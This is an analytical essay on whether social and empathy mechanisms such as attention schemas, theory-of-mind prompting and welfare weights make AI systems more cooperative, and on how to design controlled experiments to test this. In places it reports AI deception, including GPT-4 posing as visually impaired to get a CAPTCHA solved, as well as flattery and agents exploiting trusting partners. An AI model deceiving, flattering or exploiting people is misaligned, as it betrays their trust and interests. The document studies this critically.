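# Testing whether social and empathy mechanisms make AI systems more cooperative with people

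## The claim under test

People get along partly because each can guess what the others believe, want and feel, and partly because most care what happens to the others. Some AI researchers propose giving AI systems similar capacities. The term *social toolkit* covers any mechanism that developers add to an AI system so that it models other minds, models itself, or gives weight to others' interests. These researchers hope that a system with such a toolkit will cooperate better with people than the same system without one. A controlled experiment can test this causal claim if the experimenters first define what the mechanism should do and what counts as cooperation.

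Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, has argued for this idea for years. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, "Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths", he called consciousness "part of the tool kit that evolution gave us" to make humans empathetic and prosocial. The news site Futurism quoted the essay's main passages. Without consciousness, he wrote, people would be sociopaths, because they would lack the tools for prosocial behaviour. He considered the chatbots of the day toys, but worried about a sociopathic machine with the power to make important decisions. AE Studio's *What's Consciousness?* recounts that the essay came partly out of Graziano's work with a technology company to test hypotheses about conscious experience. He makes the same argument in a podcast interview summarised in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, where he grants that large language models have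 some of the components of consciousness but says they lack the stable, automatic self-models that humans have.

Graziano uses "sociopath" to mean an agent that lacks the capacity to perceive other people as having minds. An article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, uses the word more loosely for language models that suddenly produce racist or murderous text. A perfectly civil model could still be a sociopath in Graziano's sense.

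### From self-model to cooperation

A brain cannot process everything in depth, so signals compete and only a few are processed fully, which is roughly what neuroscientists mean by attention. Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, applies the control engineering principle that a good controller contains a model of the thing it controls. The brain controls the arm with the help of a body schema, a rough internal model of the body's shape and movement. He reasons that it should also control attention with the help of an attention schema, a simplified model that an agent builds of its own attention. Researchers can test this part of the argument by building the same artificial agent with and without the schema and comparing how well each version controls its attention. Graziano admits that he does not know whether computers, which can process more information than brains and do it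 faster, would benefit from an attention schema.

An attention schema leaves out the details of how attention physically works. An agent that describes itself from its schema will therefore report a mental grasp of the apple in front of it, but will find no physical properties to ascribe to that grasp. On Graziano's theory, this is why people claim to be conscious. He emphasizes that the theory explains how a machine comes to *claim* subjective experience, not how anything could have it.

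So no experiment on cooperation will settle whether a machine feels anything. The toolkit, on his account, is a body of information that engineers can put in or leave out, and they can measure its effect on behaviour whatever they think about machine experience. That independence is useful because Schwitzgebel, in a 2026 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, expects society to have to decide how to treat AI systems before it has adequate grounds for calling them conscious or not. But a good result would not answer the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, against creating machines that are conscious or even seem conscious.

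Graziano extends the argument from the self to other people. He proposes that the model which tracks one's own attention can also track someone else's, and that this helps predict what they will do. In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, Graziano (2019) imagines a machine that has to predict a man's behaviour in a small room. There is a doughnut on a table under the light, a puddle on the floor in front of it, and a phone on a dim shelf in the corner. The machine is given the man's beliefs, desires and goals. Graziano argues that it still needs to know which object has caught the man's attention, because people act on what they attend to. An experimenter can test this by scoring the machine's predictions. Comparisons of artificial agents by Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, and by Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention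 Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, support this step of the argument, though the agents interacted only with one another.

The whole case for safety rests on the remaining claim, that a machine able to read people will treat them well. In the 2017 paper, Graziano calls the ability to attribute consciousness to oneself and others the root of empathy, and he writes that machines without it cannot treat people with humanistic care. Behavioural tests can check this claim too, but only if they use human partners and a situation where care would make a difference to them. In his newspaper essay, Graziano proposed a reverse Turing test, in which the computer has to tell whether it is talking to a human or to another computer. Passing that test would not show that the computer cares about people, because a program that searches the internet for fraud victims would also need to tell humans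 from computers.

### Understanding and concern

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants, intends or feels, and to predict its behaviour from that. *Concern* is a disposition to act for another's benefit. In Graziano's room, a machine needs only theory of mind to work out that the man has seen the doughnut but not the puddle, and to predict what he will do. It can use that prediction equally well to warn him or to tell an accomplice when to take the phone.

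Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, finds that theory of mind has the same two uses in language models, helping people and deceiving them. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want advice, a completed form or a lesson in how tax works, and a model that infers which one will serve that person better. But studies of human deception suggest that lying also takes the ability to foresee and influence another's mental state. Street cites the case in which GPT-4 posed as a person with a visual impairment to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Flattery falls between help and deceit, because a model that predicts how its answers will make users feel can please them now at the expense of what they want in the long run. Street also separates cognitive empathy, which is understanding how another person feels, from affective empathy,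 which is sharing the feeling, and ties theory of mind to the cognitive kind. Even affective empathy is not the same as concern, since a person who shares someone's distress may walk away instead of helping.

The main objection to Graziano is that manipulators understand other minds too. Byrnes (2020) makes this point in passing in *Book review: Rethinking Consciousness*, where he lists both understanding people and deceiving them as uses for a model of their attention. He still finds it "not an unreasonable idea" to build advanced AI with attention schemas for safety. However, he presumes that the proposal includes other human-like emotions, which suggests that he does not expect an attention schema to make AI safe by itself.

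Graziano's likely reply is in his 2017 paper, where he discusses human sociopaths. He writes that they are evidently conscious and may know intellectually that other people have minds, but appear not to perceive those minds automatically, so other people are mechanical objects to them. On this view, a manipulator has only the intellectual knowledge. A language model might likewise infer what a person would perceive automatically about other minds, which would fit the remark in the PRISM interview that such models have their pieces of the puzzle at the level of concepts. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper from Graziano's laboratory, similarly describes dehumanisation as a disconnect between how people view their own minds and those of others.

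The reply makes the claim more precise but leaves a gap between perceiving minds and caring about them. Some cruelty depends on a vivid sense that the victim feels it, and a con man may perceive his mark's hopes as automatically as a friend would. Graziano also claims only that the capacity to see minds is necessary for humanistic care, whereas an experiment that adds this capacity tests the stronger claim that doing so increases cooperation. If nothing changes, he can answer that some other ingredient was missing. If the system gets better at reading people and exploits them more, that would support the objection. A sensible experiment would therefore vary understanding and concern separately. An attention schema bears on understanding, so concern needs some other treatment. One candidate is training for self-other overlap, the degree to which a model's internal activations are alike when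 it processes matched inputs about itself and about someone else.

### Cooperation as behaviour

Motives are hard to observe in a machine, so a test has to measure what the system does. A workable definition is that a system cooperates when it accepts a loss or risk to itself by choosing an action that benefits its partner, or would benefit the partner if the partner did the same.

The definition deliberately leaves out motive, because people can cooperate without any concern for each other. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, quotes David Hume on learning to do another man a service "without bearing him any real kindness", in the expectation of a service in return.

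Cooperation differs from obedience, and Graziano wants machines that are, in PRISM's words, "genuinely cooperative rather than merely compliant". An obedient system cooperates only as far as its instructions require. If its owner tells it to win as much as possible from a stranger, it will work against the stranger. Street points out that a system should sometimes thwart its user, for instance when the user wants to harm someone. Politeness is even easier to mistake for cooperation because language models are so good at it, and a system can apologise warmly while taking someone's money. Experimenters should measure cooperation by the system's choices and record the tone of its messages separately.

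Skill at a shared task is the lookalike that is hardest to tell from cooperativeness. In one experiment by Farrell and colleagues, two agents had to predict each other to paint a scene together. Both did well if the picture came out well, so neither had to give anything up, and a high score showed good prediction. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates the difference with two men in a rowboat who have a hot dinner waiting across the lake. They sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and each prefers to row whatever the other does. Skyrms calls this the Prisoner's Delight, and a man who rows in it has shown only that he wants his dinner. If the men instead sit side by side with one oar each, the boat goes in circles unless both row, and the situation is a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars but no dinner is waiting, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

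### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a *social dilemma*, in which each party gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. Both players choose at the same time. In each cell below, the system's payoff comes first and the person's second.

| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **System cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **System defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

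Suppose the system cares only about its own points and believes that the person will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating earns it 3*q* on average, while defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting always earns 1 + *q* more, so better prediction cannot give a selfish system a reason to cooperate in a single round. If anything, better prediction can strengthen the incentive to defect by identifying people who will cooperate, because defecting gains 2 points against someone sure to cooperate but only 1 against someone sure to defect.

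The stag hunt goes back to a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if all keep to their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. It is a *coordination game*, in which each party does best by matching the other's choice. Skyrms's 2001 lecture gives it these payoffs:

| | Person hunts stag | Person hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **System hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **System hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

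Hunting the stag now earns 4*q* points on average, where *q* is the probability that the person also hunts it, and the hare earns 3 either way. The stag is therefore the better choice only when *q* exceeds three quarters. A cautious player who thinks the odds are even expects 2 points from the stag and takes the hare, which is why Skyrms concludes that the players need some trust. Here a better theory of mind can produce cooperation without any concern for the other player. A system that correctly infers that the person is 90 per cent likely to hunt the stag expects 3.6 points from hunting it too, and does so.

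The same treatment can thus have different effects in the two games. A system that has merely become better at recognizing cooperative partners should hunt stag more often, but this would not explain more cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. That could come from concern for the other player or from a habit of cooperating that the system picked up in training.

This is less clear when the game is repeated, because over a long series of rounds a selfish system with some foresight can look just like a considerate one. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with a probability of 0.6. Two retaliators, who cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good, average 7.5 points each over the whole game. A player who always defects averages 6.5 against a retaliator, who gets 1.5, and two constant defectors get 2.5 each. The best reply to a retaliator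 is now to cooperate, and the best reply to a constant defector is still to defect, which is the structure of a stag hunt. With the payoffs above, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of another round exceeds one half. Skyrms works through the same transformation with slightly different numbers.

### What makes the experiment controlled

Suppose 400 people each play one of these games with an AI system, half with a version that has the toolkit and half with a version that lacks it. The experimenters should assign the versions at random. If people could choose, trusting people might prefer the version that sounded more sympathetic, and they might well cooperate more with any partner. Random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people roughly evenly across both groups, and does the same for traits nobody measured.

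The two versions of the AI system should differ only in the mechanism. Farrell and colleagues, for example, compared agents that had an attention schema with agents that did not. This condition is easy to break. If the version with the mechanism also had more training or longer instructions, or wrote friendlier messages, any of these might explain a rise in cooperation.

Finally, the experimenters specify their outcomes before the first game. They write down which choice they will count, in which rounds, and how large a difference would matter. A trial like this produces dozens of measures, from points won to the warmth of the chat. If the toolkit has no effect and the team checks twenty independent measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 64 per cent. Some results can also look good when they are bad. A system that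 wins more points after treatment may have coordinated better with the human player or exploited them, and the team can tell which only if it planned to record that player's points too.

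## Treatments that improve a system's model of other minds

An experimenter who tries to improve a system's theory of mind first has to show that it improved. This takes a *manipulation check*, which measures whether the treatment changed the mechanism it targets. Suppose a team adds a prompt meant to help the system understand people, has 400 people play a game with the system, and finds no difference in cooperation. Without the check, the team cannot tell whether the prompt failed to improve the system's understanding or whether better understanding doesn't increase cooperation. The right check depends on how the treatment works and what it gives the system.

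### Prompts

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are based on a test for children. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the ball is still there. Language models often go wrong by using everything in the story to answer, including what Sally did not see.

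*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a prompting method intended to keep a model from using facts a character doesn't know when it answers questions about that character's beliefs. In one example, a woman making a customer's latte fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk behind her back. The model must say which latte she believes the customer got. SimToM does this in two calls. In the first, the model receives the full story and returns only the events the woman knows about, which leaves out the swap. In the second, it receives only this shortened story and the question, so it cannot use the swap in its answer. On false-belief questions from a benchmark called ToMi, GPT-3.5 scored 81 per cent with SimToM, against 34 per cent when it reasoned step by step about the full story. Combining both steps in a single prompt worked much less well.

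Those models date from 2023, and other models may gain far less. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried SimToM on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model's accuracy on OpenToM, a set of story questions, rose only from 46 to 50 per cent.

A model can also answer questions about beliefs correctly and still fail to act on them. Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, used stories in which two men, Owen and Nathan, both plan to wear the same suit. Owen last saw it in the cupboard, but Nathan has since moved it. GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of questions correctly when asked directly where someone would look. When asked which man it should help by telling him where the suit was, it was right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for guessing. Scores rose steeply when the researchers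 supplied the inference that Owen would look in the cupboard. The model could apparently use this inference but often failed to make it when it was relevant. A prompt called Foresee and Reflect, which instructs the model to predict what will happen to each character and then consider which action would help with the difficulties ahead, raised GPT-4's score to 71 per cent.

A test of whether a prompt improves a system's model of other minds should require the system to make a choice as well as answer a question. In a cooperation experiment, the system could predict each partner's next move before making its own, and the experimenters could record how often its predictions were right and whether its moves followed from them.

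Theory-of-mind prompts written for stories also need rewriting for conversation. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted two of them, perspective-taking and Foresee and Reflect, in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, which also tested four theory-of-mind methods with users. Their perspective-taking prompt tells the model to infer how much the user knows, what the user wants to achieve and what information is missing, and then to fit the answer to that. Their version of Foresee and Reflect asks for the need behind the question and the likely follow-up questions, but it also asks for a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". Using it unchanged in a cooperation experiment would alter the system's tone as well as its understanding of the user, so the control system would need the same instruction about tone.

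Gong and colleagues ran a manipulation check on stories rewritten in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of 1,200 questions rose from 49.0 to 51.3 per cent with the perspective-taking prompt. That gain is little more than one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples. A cooperation trial with a treatment this weak would provide little evidence about theory of mind, whatever its result.

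### Fine-tuning on questions about minds

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it needs no special prompt afterward. The training data are stories with questions whose answers the developers know. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the narrator steps out of a hotel lobby, a man named Liam moves a letter opener into a briefcase, and the model must say which room the narrator thinks Liam will search for it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Zhong and colleagues gave one point for the right format and one for the right answer.

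A model can score well on some theory-of-mind benchmarks without any theory of mind. One benchmark, Hi-ToM, contains nested questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Zhong and colleagues found that a model can answer 95 per cent of them correctly with a single rule, which is to give the object's location when the outermost character, here Nathan, leaves the scene. The rule works for 99 per cent of the most deeply nested questions. They found shortcuts of some kind in four of the eight benchmarks they audited.

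Training on these flawed datasets can lower a model's accuracy on other tests. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on one of them, ExploreToM, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 62 to 96 per cent, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44 to 34 per cent. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports the same pattern after reinforcement learning. The trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent on OpenToM, which was not in their training data, compared with 59.2 per cent for the untrained model. A model trained on ExploreToM dropped from 27 to 14.5 per cent on questions about who knows what in a conversation.

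Clean data gave much better results. On OpenToM, which passed the audit, supervised fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's score from 46 to 83 per cent, and reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised it to 89. Zhong and colleagues also report that the second method generalised better to unfamiliar material. Fine-tuning may therefore be a far stronger treatment than a prompt, but showing this requires a test from a different source, and that test needs an audit too. Their audit takes little work. They ask a language model to propose rules that might give the answers away, turn each rule into a small program, and flag the test if any program beats guessing by 20 percentage points. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable to such rules than questions about who last saw an object where.

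Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. In simulated counselling conversations, Gong and colleagues found that both kinds of fine-tuning significantly lowered a Llama model's safety and ethics scores. If the treated system then behaved worse towards people, its improved model of other minds would be only one possible explanation.

### Hypotheses about the partner

Prompts and fine-tuning leave no separate record of what the system takes its partner to be like. A module that keeps such a record is easier to inspect. Cross, Xiang and colleagues, in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent in which a language model receives a log of past moves and rewards and writes several guesses about the other player's strategy, for example that he is countering the agent's last move. Each guess yields a prediction of his next move. The module then updates the guess's value *V*:

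*V* ← *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plan on it. A guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76), and one miss then drops it to 0.23. This quick drop is useful when a partner changes strategy, but one careless move by a person would also erase most of the value a correct guess had built up.

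Because the module predicts the partner's move in advance, experimenters can do the manipulation check simply by comparing its accuracy with that of a crude rule, such as assuming that the partner will repeat the last move. Cross and colleagues tested the agent with artificial partners in a cooking task, a version of the prisoner's dilemma and a competitive game that rewards players for exploiting predictable opponents. The agent used the same module to help a fellow cook and to compete with a rival, and it outperformed the other language-model agents in most scenarios of every game.

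People can also correct such a record themselves. *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), includes an account of SAMI, an agent that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to one another. A student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI lists her under Seoul. When she objects, a supervising layer traces the mistake to the step that extracted places from her post, corrects the record and explains the correction. The check compares the record with what the student confirms.

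The value score in Hypothetical Minds is a rough substitute for Bayesian inference, which other methods carry out more directly. They work backwards from what a person does to what the person probably wants:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the man in Graziano's room is equally likely to want the doughnut or the phone, and he steps towards the shelf. If a man who wants the phone would take that step 80 per cent of the time and a man who wants the doughnut 20 per cent, the probability that he wants the phone rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A second such step raises it to 94 per cent. Outside a toy example, it is hard to decide which goals and beliefs to consider and how likely each would make the action. AutoToM, one of the methods that Gong and colleagues review, has a language model propose the goals and beliefs and estimate those likelihoods, and it revises the whole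 model of the person while the answer remains uncertain. Another, Thought-Tracing, keeps a pool of written hypotheses about what someone is thinking, weights each by how well it fits events, and redraws the pool to favour those that fit. With the Qwen model, AutoToM scored 57 per cent on OpenToM, a little better than SimToM and far below fine-tuning.

A Bayesian method produces a probability, so the check should test whether that probability is right. When the system gives partners an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, about 80 per cent of them should cooperate. A system that always predicts its partner's more likely move but is overconfident would fail this check and take bad risks in a stag hunt.

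### Anticipating the user's reply

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that trains an assistant to predict how the user will react to a draft before the user sees it. At each turn, the assistant takes the conversation so far as input and either asks a question, submits the last draft it showed, or writes a new one. When it writes a new draft, it predicts the user's reply and checks that reply against a fixed list of phrases that signal dissatisfaction. If it finds any, it revises the draft, up to three times. The user sees only the final version.

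Training this loop requires replies to drafts that the assistant never sent. Zeng and colleagues got them from a simulated user, a larger language model that answered the discarded drafts after each conversation. One part of the training teaches the assistant to predict those replies. The other part is reinforcement learning, which rewards the assistant for solving the task and deducts a little for the user's effort.

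The assistant solved 79.6 per cent of mathematics problems, against 77.8 per cent for a version with the same prompt and drafting loop but no prediction training. The difference of about 1.8 points is roughly the standard error of either score. The same model after ordinary reinforcement learning solved 74.1 per cent, but it also differed in its prompt and in the drafting loop. Zeng and colleagues made six comparisons that isolated prediction training, across mathematics, coding and writing, with and without the deduction for effort, and the training raised the score in all six. The largest gain was in coding, where the share of unit tests passed rose from 48.1 to 54.4 per cent. The training also reduced the number of replies the simulated user had to write, by 8 per cent in coding and 17 per cent in writing. It probably helps, though by less than the comparison with ordinary reinforcement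 learning suggests.

The manipulation check is better than in most of this literature because it measures the ability that the treatment targets and includes a control. Zeng and colleagues scored the overlap in wording between predicted and actual replies from 0 to 100. In coding, the score was 43.8 with prediction training and 12.8 without it, and in writing it was 35.8 and 15.8. The difference was smaller in mathematics (19.7 and 14.0), where a reply may concern any line of a long solution.

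These results all come from simulated users who wanted the same thing as the assistant, a finished task. An assistant that revises until it predicts a satisfied reply is close to the flatterer that Street describes. Here the reward discourages flattery because it depends on right answers, working code and a match with a reference document. Rewarding the user's satisfaction instead would remove that safeguard, so the revision loop would also need monitoring if developers changed the reward.

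### Attention schemas

Unlike all these methods, Graziano's proposal starts by giving the system a model of itself. The earliest experiments used single agents that had to track and catch a ball on a noisy screen. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) found that an agent with spare capacity can develop an attention schema through training, so designers do not have to build one in. The schema was most useful when the agent could not easily work out the state of its attention from what it was attending to.

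Liu and colleagues then compared five ways of connecting attention to a network that monitors it, using tasks in which teams of agents avoided ghosts or cleaned a maze. In the best arrangement, the monitoring network predicted the outcome of attention and switched off parts of it. They called the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal".

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, then found something that may explain why a self-model helps others. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict their own internal activations. Training minimised a combined loss:

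*L* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*L*<sub>c</sub> + (*w*<sub>s</sub>/*n*)(*â* − *a*)²

*L*<sub>c</sub> is the error on the classification task, *a* stands for the *n* activations, *â* stands for the network's predictions of them, and the two weights set how much each term counts. Training can shrink the last term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The networks became simpler on two measures of complexity, but they usually did not become more accurate. Premakumar and colleagues suggested that such a network would also be easier for others to predict but did not test that.

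Farrell, Ziman and Graziano used a transformer image classifier as their control network. It cuts a picture into patches and computes attention scores, which determine how strongly each patch influences the result. The version with an attention schema passes the attended picture to a recurrent network, which predicts the final attention scores and produces a mask that sets some of them to zero. Training put 95 per cent of the weight on classifying pictures and 5 per cent on predicting attention.

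One network, the sender, classified pictures, and the researchers saved its attention scores. They scrambled half of these records and left the rest intact. Another network, the receiver, had also learned to classify pictures. The researchers froze all but its last layers and retrained it to tell intact records from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Mean accuracy of the receiver | Sender with schema | Sender without schema |
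|---|---|---|
| **Receiver with schema** | 80.87% | 54.58% |
| **Receiver without schema** | 70.61% | 52.78% |

Giving the receiver a schema raised accuracy by 6 points on average, while giving the sender one raised it by 22. In the analysis of variance, the sender's schema had a partial eta squared of 0.57, against 0.09 for the receiver's. (This measure is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.) The sender's readability therefore mattered much more than the receiver's skill at reading. In the table, even a receiver with a schema scored barely above chance when the sender had none, which suggests that the sender's patterns were not regular enough to learn. Training a sender to predict itself favors regular patterns, as Premakumar and colleagues found.

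A less interesting possible explanation is that scrambling is easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros. The records from senders with a schema had many zeros because they included the effect of the mask. A control network with a mask but no training in self-prediction would distinguish between the two explanations.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether a network with a schema was better merely because it was more complex. A more complex network should also learn other new tasks more easily, so they retrained networks with and without a schema on a different picture classification task. They found no significant difference (*p* = 0.46). They admit that null results call for caution, and this one is weak evidence because, by their own calculation, the test had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed.

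In the last experiment two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn both chose pixels without knowing the other's current choice, and both received the same reward:

*R* = 0.5 × *n*<sub>discovery</sub> / (1 + 1.7 × *n*<sub>overlap</sub>)

The reward's numerator counts newly coloured pixels, and its denominator counts pixels that both networks chose. With 20 new pixels, the reward is 10 if there is no overlap and about 3.7 if a single pixel overlaps, so the reward strongly favours networks that anticipate each other. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for pairs in which only one did, and 1.76 for pairs in which neither did.

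In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more as training went on. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, which could not predict its partner and so coloured cautiously. This agrees with the sender's larger effect in the earlier experiment. But the partner could have coloured more simply because the network with the schema left it more room.

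No people took part in any of these experiments, and the two colouring agents shared one reward, so neither could be generous to the other or betray it. Farrell and colleagues note that being easy to read is probably a disadvantage in competition. It is not yet known whether a network that another network can read is also easier for a person to read. An experiment could test this by asking people to predict the system's next move. This would be the right manipulation check for an attention schema, alongside a test of how well the system predicts people.

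### From prediction to cooperation

How much cooperation better prediction produces depends on the game and the players. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, a selfish system should hunt the stag only if it puts the chance that its partner will do so above 0.75. If 60 out of 100 people hunt the stag whatever the system does, a system that knows only this average always takes the hare. A system with a theory of mind that reads each person correctly 80 per cent of the time will identify 56 people as stag hunters and be right about 48 of them. That is 86 per cent, which is above the threshold, so it hunts the stag with all 56. The number of successful hunts rises from 0 to 48, although the system is still selfish.

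The same improvement has the opposite effect among more trusting people. If 80 out of 100 people hunt the stag, a system that knows only this average hunts the stag with everyone. With better predictions, it stops doing so with the 32 people it expects to hunt hare, although 16 of them would have hunted the stag.

| Stag hunters among 100 people | The system's information | Successful stag hunts | System's average points | People's average points |
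|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Average only | 0 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 60 | Reads 80% correctly | 48 | 3.24 | 3.12 |
| 80 | Average only | 80 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 80 | Reads 80% correctly | 64 | 3.52 | 3.16 |

The system gains from reading people better in both groups, but people in the trusting group lose. An experimenter therefore needs to know how often people hunt the stag before predicting the direction of the treatment's effect. The threshold also means that a real improvement may have no effect. In the group with 60 stag hunters, the system has to read more than two thirds of people correctly before it hunts the stag with anyone. A treatment that raised its accuracy from 55 to 65 per cent would pass its manipulation check without changing any choices.

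The person also has a threshold for joining the hunt, and someone who thinks the system is only 60 per cent likely to hunt the stag will sensibly take the hare. If the treatment makes the system easier to predict, and the system does hunt the stag, people may become confident enough to join it even though its own predictions are no better than before. Farrell and colleagues' larger effect would then appear in the people's choices.

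A selfish system defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whatever it predicts the other player will do, so if a theory-of-mind treatment makes a system cooperate there, selfish prediction can't explain the change. The prompt may have implicitly asked the system to be supportive. Or the system may already have given some weight to the other player's points, or been willing to cooperate with anyone it expected to do the same, and only needed help recognising such a player.

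## Treatments that make a system weigh other people's interests

Developers can give a system a reason to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma by changing what it tries to maximise. In the simplest version, it picks the action with the highest expected value of

*U* = (1 − *λ*) × own payoff + *λ* × partner's payoff

The *welfare weight* *λ* is the share of a system's objective that goes to its partner's payoff. A system with a weight of 0 optimizes only its own payoff, and one with a weight of 0.5 counts both players' payoffs equally.

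### How large the weight has to be

Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier and suppose the system expects the person to cooperate with probability *p*. If the person cooperates, then cooperating costs the system 2 points (it gets 3 instead of 5) and gains the person 3. If the person defects, cooperating costs the system only 1 point and gains the person 4. On average it costs the system 1 + *p* and gains the person 4 − *p*, so the system cooperates when

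*λ*(4 − *p*) > (1 − *λ*)(1 + *p*)

The terms in *λp* cancel, which leaves

*λ* > (1 + *p*)/5

A system that is sure the person will defect therefore cooperates if its weight is above 0.2, but one that is sure the person will cooperate needs a weight above 0.4. The second threshold is higher because the system gains more and the person loses less when the system defects against a cooperator than when it defects against a defector.

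A system with a weight of 0.3 cooperates only while *p*, its estimate of the probability that the person will cooperate, is below one half. Suppose 40 out of 100 people cooperate whatever the system does. A system given only this average cooperates with everyone. If a theory-of-mind treatment lets it predict each person's choice correctly 80 per cent of the time, it defects against the 44 people it classifies as cooperators, 32 of whom do cooperate.

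| System with a weight of 0.3 | Knows the average only | Reads 80% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People it cooperates with | 100 | 56 |
| Average points of the 40 cooperators | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Average points of the 60 defectors | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| System's average points | 1.20 | 1.96 |

The system does better by its own standard, since the average value of *U* rises from 2.10 to 2.20. But trusting people lose most of their points, while defectors lose few. If 60 people cooperate instead of 40, the same treatment makes the system more cooperative. It goes from defecting against everyone to cooperating with 44 people, though 32 of them are defectors.

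In the stag hunt, by contrast, evidence that the partner is trustworthy always pushes a system with this objective towards cooperating. The system should hunt the stag when the chance that the person will do so exceeds 0.75 × (1 − *λ*), so a weight of *λ* = 0.3 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.525.

A manipulation check can measure the weight, *λ*, without involving prediction. The experimenters offer the system a series of choices in which it can give up *c* points so that the partner gains *b*. The system should accept when *λ* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With a weight of 0.3, for example, it gives up 3 points only if the partner gains more than 7. This check is most useful for language models, because a developer can't look up *λ* in their code.

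### Agents with a fixed weight

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents with this objective and had them play the prisoner's dilemma against each other for 100 rounds. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which here is the expected payoff with its sign reversed. Some of the agents also learn about their partner. They keep several hypotheses about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and empathic it is, reweight them after every move, and get a bonus for actions likely to reveal the partner's own welfare weight.

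In the cleanest comparison, pairs of selfish agents never cooperated together, whether or not they learned about each other. Pairs that had the same learning module and gave each other's interests a weight of 0.6 cooperated together in 95 per cent of rounds. Better prediction alone therefore did not lead these selfish agents to cooperate together, as the payoffs imply for players who look only one round ahead.

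With equal weights on both sides, mutual cooperation rose steeply around the threshold:

| Weight of both agents | Mutual cooperation without learning | Mutual cooperation with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The derivation can explain why learning raised cooperation at weights of 0.3 and 0.4, although the result seems to contradict it. The agents choose with some randomness. At the noise setting that Albarracin and colleagues report, an agent with a weight of 0.3 that is certain its partner will cooperate cooperates only 12 per cent of the time. Two such agents would both cooperate in 1.4 per cent of rounds, close to the 1.5 per cent in the table. Agents that learn find out that their partner is less likely to cooperate than they had assumed, and at this weight that makes them cooperate more.

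Learning had little to correct against a partner with a weight of 0.7, which almost always cooperates. It raised mutual cooperation only from 11.7 to 13.7 per cent, so the agent still exploited this partner in most rounds. The formula gives this small rise if the learned estimate of *p* was about 0.96 instead of 1, though the bonus for information may also have contributed.

Figures this close to the threshold need careful interpretation. For an agent with a weight of 0.2 facing that same partner without learning, one analysis in the paper gives about 49 per cent mutual cooperation and another gives 1.8 per cent. The formula gives 50 per cent if the agent expects defection and 1.8 per cent if it expects cooperation, so the two analyses probably used opposite expectations.

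A high weight makes the agent easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a weight of 0.6 earned nothing while the partner took 5 points a round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, because nothing in its objective lowers the weight for a partner who exploits it.

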